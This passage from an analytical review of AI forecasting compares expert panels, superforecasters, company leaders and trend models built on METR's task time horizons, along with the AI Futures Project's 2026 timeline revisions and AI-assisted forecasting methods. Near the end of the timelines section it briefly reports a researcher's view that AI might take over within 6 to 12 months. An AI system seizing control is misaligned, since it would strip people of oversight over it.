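Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. They were reasonably well calibrated on benchmarks, where the ranges contained the true value 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench. They were overconfident about revenue, where the ranges contained it only 58% of the time.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than the others did, but the two groups scored about equally well. In this contest, as in the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions was not associated with a particular view of the long run.

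### Researchers, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd's October 2026 comparison also covers the leaders of AI companies, who had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that things company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scored the leaders more harshly. It counted only one of five settled predictions as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would surpass the intelligence of any human by the end of it. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the ledger collects the most prominent ones, which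 are likely to be the boldest. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, whereas Todd measures how late it was. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, so the prediction about code was wrong about 2025 but much less wrong about the direction. Neither scorer covers everything the leaders said, and a result that takes 18 months instead of the promised six could still ruin a budget.

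Events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies may prove too high.

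The cautious majority did better on jobs and growth. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds none. Smaller effects are still possible. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues mentioned evidence that AI might be reducing entry-level hiring in the most exposed occupations. LEAP's median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2023. Some panellists blamed the drop on the wider economy rather than AI.

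A planner who raised every AI forecast by the same factor in 2025 would therefore have made those about mathematics and revenue more accurate but those about employment less accurate. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split in a well-known earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, so a good record of forecasting benchmark results may become less useful.

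The order of the groups may also change. By spring 2026, the superforecasters predicted earlier dates than the experts did for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon, and had raised their estimate of AI's importance by nearly twice as much as the experts had.

### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

Todd attributes his low benchmark forecasts to two mistakes that many panellists probably shared. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

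Suppose a model's task time horizon is one hour and may double every eight months or every four. After two years it will be 8 hours on the slow trend and 64 on the fast one. A forecaster who can't tell which will hold, and assumes a number of doublings halfway between, predicts about 23 hours. That is too high or too low by a factor of nearly three, unless the actual pace falls between the two trends. Over ten years the trends give 15 and 30 doublings, and the halfway forecast is wrong by a factor of about 180 whichever trend holds. Reporting both outcomes with a probability for each would be more informative, but a panel that publishes only a median omits this information.

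Todd's other mistake was to read progress on a logarithmic scale as if it were linear. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the next step of the same size may take it to 8% rather than 6%. A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so people often assume that the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor. In the table, the score starts at 2% and its odds double each period.

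| Periods elapsed | Adding the same number of points each time | Doubling the odds each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 7 | 16% | 72% |

The two forecasters give the same forecast after one period, but after seven, one expects a system that fails most of the test and the other expects one that passes it. LEAP's experts expected the hard programming score to rise from 14% in 2026 to 33% in 2030, which is closer to the first column. The curve in the last column flattens as it nears 100%, so a forecaster who has learned only that benchmark scores rise quickly will instead overestimate progress near the top, as the forecasters of SWE-bench Verified may have done.

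Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. He could correct them because he had written down numerical forecasts for dates a few months away.

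## Trend models and faster-updating designs

A forecaster can extend a measured series to find when it reaches a chosen level, instead of asking a panel for a date. Anyone can check the arithmetic and repeat it when a new measurement appears. For AI research, the usual starting point is METR's task time horizon.

### From a doubling time to a date

METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each AI model six times on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve for the chance p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. One way to write the curve is:

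p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes the chance of success fall faster as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI models usually finish them several times faster than people.

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches a target H after:

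months = d × log₂(H/H₀)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or 31.3 times as long, so the horizon must double about 4.97 times to reach that length. This takes 27.3 months if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, or 19.9 months if it doubles every 4.

| Target | Doublings needed | Date if d = 5.5 months | Date if d = 4 months |
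|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 4.97 | March 2028 | July 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.55 | October 2029 | September 2028 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.14 | July 2030 | April 2029 |

The faster pace saves 1.5 months per doubling, so it brings the nearest target forward by about seven months and the furthest by 15.

An error in the starting length matters less. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but at the faster pace, starting from either end moves the working-year date by less than five months. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

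The calculation means little over ten years. A decade contains about 22 doublings of 5.5 months, which would turn a 320-minute horizon into one of roughly 10,000 working years. Even a one-year horizon is unclear in meaning, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require people to work together.

### Where judgement comes back in

The forecaster has to decide how much of the past to include. METR's doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at those three rates gives a working-year horizon in mid-2030, December 2028 and December 2027, respectively.

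Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than the alternatives it tried, but that fit doesn't show how long exponential growth will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the 2026 figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Others expect each doubling to come faster than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in November 2027 and passes every finite length by March 2029. If each takes 10% longer, it reaches a working year in February 2030. In one influential model, according to METR (2026), changing this setting alone can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

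The same proportional increase in task length may not be equally hard at every length either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models progressed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so trends fitted to those years may exaggerate the underlying pace of progress.

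A forecaster also has to choose what kind of work the forecast covers. A computer can check whether a model has succeeded at most of METR's tasks. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks, including one in which AI models designed new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch AI's own work.

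The 33-fold gap that Naam found between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal ones is about five doublings. If work inside OpenAI is the right target, the dates in the table should be about 20 months later at the faster pace, and later still if the internal horizon keeps growing more slowly. Naam acknowledges the objections that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies he studied.

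Finally, AI may speed up the research that improves AI. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers tried to make a training script run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study covered only one well-defined task, and a laboratory's overall progress may not speed up by the same factor. A forecaster who shortens the doubling time to allow for AI's help also risks counting that help twice, because recent measurements may already include some of it.

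### The AI Futures Project in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes a model that combines such trends with its authors' judgements. The model's main milestone for much of 2026 was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | What changed |
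|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doubling and, for Kokotajlo, an easier target |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up and company revenue added as methods |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simpler calculation above, the two changes move the date 22 months earlier, from July 2030 to September 2028. About 15 of those months come from the shorter doubling time and the rest from the shorter horizon, for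 which there is no measurement.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) concedes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite horizon does. It prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is today's uplift and u − 1 doubles every d months, uplift reaches U after d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)] months. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028.

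These inputs were uncertain too. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift, which would move the date to about spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. He chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower and who served, in effect, as a very small expert panel.

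Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar median dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be from separate teams. The uncertainty was also much wider than the medians suggest, with Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles at June 2027 and October 2070.

The largest revision came in November, after METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for 80% of a twofold speed-up in Anthropic's progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, defined as AI so capable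 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

One of their methods was to keep only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. If a model runs 1,000 simulations and fewer than 40 pass this filter, the result depends on a small, unusual group. Filtering also assumes that the model was sound and events took one of its less likely paths. The surprise could equally mean the model was wrong or METR's estimate was too high. They discuss errors in the model, call that analysis highly preliminary, and warn that they published quickly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

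METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and there would be much less reason for the revision. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from narrowing the range, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that even if AI takes over AI research, progress in other fields may depend on collecting data in those fields, and that METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

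Several other commentators revised their forecasts that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Much of this responded to the same partly redacted document, so these revisions should not count as independent confirmations.

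### Why expert panels give later dates

The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Part of the gap between these dates and 2027 exists because the forecasts are for different milestones.

| Milestone | Ability required | Other conditions |
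|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Software engineering at an AI company | None on public release |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research at an AI company | None on public release |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at the level of top experts | None on public release |
| The panel's AGI | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than nine in ten professionals | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
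| The survey's HLMI | Every task, including physical ones | Cheaper than human workers |

These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, since a company could automate its own research in 2027 while the last two milestones remained decades away. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. Top-expert-dominating AI is in most respects at least as demanding a milestone as the panel's AGI, apart from the conditions on sale and cost. The AI Futures authors gave it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the typical panellist's overall chance of AGI by 2036 was under 20%. Waiting for a product launch and lower prices might add a few years, but probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

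The panellists also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and some presumably allowed for regulation or a deliberate pause. Much of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

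Trend forecasters have sometimes underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she judged this much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), when METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of her error was unclear.

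### How old the answers are when they appear

A trend forecaster can publish a revision within days. Most of the expert exercises took much longer. The table compares their delays with METR's 50% horizon for the best model it had measured.

| Exercise | Experts answered | Results appeared | Delay | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Until October 2022 | Summer 2023 | About 9 months | ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out |
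| AI Impacts survey of 2023 | October 2023 | Early 2024; journal version October 2025 | About 3 months; 24 months | By the journal version, the horizon had risen from 3.5 minutes to 3.6 hours |
| Ipsos study for the UK government | April–May 2024 | January 2026 | 20 months | Models that reason at length appeared |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024 | December 2024 | Still "coming soon" in October 2025 | More than 10 months | AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
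| Survey of AI reliability research | December 2024–March 2025 | May 2025 | 2 to 5 months | The horizon rose from 1 hour to 2 |
| AI Horizons sessions | April–October 2025 | November 2025 | 1 to 7 months | The horizon rose from 2 hours to 3.6 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, first waves | From June 2025 | Late 2025 | Up to about 6 months | AI reached the olympiad gold standard |
| Interviews by Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | March 2026 | About 6 months | The horizon rose from 3.6 hours to about 12 |

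Readers often use the results for much longer. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one, so the opinions they cited were more than two years old.

How much a six-month delay matters depends on the question. Six months is only 5% of a ten-year forecast, and a view about whether AI needs a new kind of architecture may not change in that time. But a statement about what current systems can't do may be wrong by the time it is published.

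Measurement has delays too. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every important release. From May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements of horizons above 16 hours, and it didn't release a suite with much longer tasks until November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

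### Rolling panels and real-time Delphi

A rolling panel avoids recruiting experts from scratch for each survey, and a monthly questionnaire can include last month's news. Progress in the field can still overtake the forecasts. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the time horizon nearly reached the level forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed.

Frequent questions make it possible to check whether people revise enough, though they don't guarantee it. If someone gives a milestone a 20% chance but already expects to say 30% in six months, they should say 30% now. A consistent forecaster's revisions should therefore average zero over many questions. If a panel's dates for many separate milestones nearly always move earlier, the panel is probably reacting too slowly, and an organiser can notice this years before any of the dates arrive. Kokotajlo's run of earlier dates in 2026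 is too short to show that he reacts too slowly, especially as many of the revisions had the same causes.

Real-time Delphi replaces the rounds with a website where experts answer, immediately see the current group result and other people's reasons, and can change their answers until the questionnaire closes. This saves the weeks between rounds, but not the time spent on recruitment, editing and official approval, which probably caused much of the 20-month delay in the UK study. It also gives early participants more influence. If the first five people all name dates around 2032, everyone after them sees that before answering. Organisers can prevent this by hiding the group result from each person until they have given a private estimate, as the IDEA protocol does. None of the exercises in the table used real-time Delphi, so they provide no evidence on whether it would have produced better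 AI forecasts.

### Delphi with a language model

Language models could also shorten the work by gathering evidence, drafting questions and summarising reasons. Speed and Metwally tested a version of Delphi that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about health and fitness. They first gave Gemini the items from six published expert exercises and told it to use only public evidence available at the time. It reproduced 95% of the conclusions. On 20 questions about chronic insomnia, it agreed with the general direction of a new panel's answers 95% of the time.

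They then put 143 questions to a panel of six senior experts on endurance running and 159 to a panel of six on strength training. Each panel reached some form of consensus on more than 90% of the questions, and the sixth expert added no new kinds of reasoning. If that held for AI, an organiser could run a small panel in days instead of recruiting a hundred people.

But a model that reproduces what AI researchers believe will also reproduce the errors they share, so its agreement with experts doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate. Gemini's training data may also have included the published conclusions, or discussions of them, even though it was instructed to use older evidence. Both applied studies had a single round and the same facilitator. In forecasting, it is probably safer to use a language model for clerical work. It could produce a summary within an hour, and the experts could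 check that it had kept their objections.

### Scenarios with warning signs

Planners can also work without a single predicted date. They describe several possible futures, decide what they would do in each, and choose observable signs they could use to tell which one is developing.

Between August 2024 and April 2025, CFG, a European think tank, built scenarios for advanced AI. Its team began with 25 factors and kept nine, each a statement that could be true or false. One was that AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. From the 512 (2⁹) possible combinations, the team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

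Discarding combinations also involves forecasting. The team ruled out combinations in which the American and Chinese governments are in an escalating race but AI research is not automated, and this alone removed 128 of the 512. If the governments start such a race before AI research is automated, an official using the scenarios will have no plan for it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest warning signs that should make planners reconsider any assumption of slow progress. Two of these are that AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. A sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a government wants rules in place before the time horizon reaches a working year and uses a two-week horizon (80 hours) as its signal. The horizon must double 4.6 more times, which takes about 19 months at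 the faster pace and 26 at the slower one. A law that takes three years would be late either way, so the government would need an earlier sign or a law drafted in advance.

Someone also has to be able to observe the sign. METR could not have reliably measured an 80-hour horizon with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. For the share of research that AI has automated, outsiders depend on companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is below CFG's threefold threshold, but the top of METR's range reaches the threshold. A planner therefore has to decide beforehand whether to act when the central estimate reaches a threshold or when the top of the range does.

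### AI forecasters

AI systems can now produce forecasts within minutes and as often as anyone wants. The most direct comparison with skilled human forecasters is ForecastBench, whose questions cover economic and other data series and events listed on forecasting platforms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which often need judgement about one-off events. But the institute compared the systems with a statistical extrapolation from the superforecasters' 2024 predictions.

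*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus from May to August 2026. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten. The forecaster de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he changed his mind in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support his new view.

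These results concern questions that resolve within weeks or months. Forecasters can often do well on such questions by looking up recent data, knowing how often similar events happen, and updating quickly. AI systems do all three well. A forecast of AI research in 2036 depends much more on which methods will still work, what governments will allow, and whether people will invent things that nobody has yet described. As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even a clear win on short-range questions wouldn't show whose forecasts for the next decade to trust.

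Testing AI on old questions doesn't solve the problem. The training data for a model released in 2026 covers the previous ten years, so if someone asks it to forecast 2026 as if from 2016, it may repeat that information instead of forecasting. Developers could train a model only on text written before 2016, but they would be using training methods that no forecaster had in 2016.

AI forecasters could still help with a ten-year exercise. An organiser might divide a forecast for 2036 into several hundred questions with deadlines between 2027 and 2036 and have AI systems answer them every week. The human panel could then focus on questions where the answers suddenly change or contradict one another. If the organiser kept every answer from the first week, the questions due in 2031 would test accuracy five years ahead, and those due in 2036 would test it ten years ahead.
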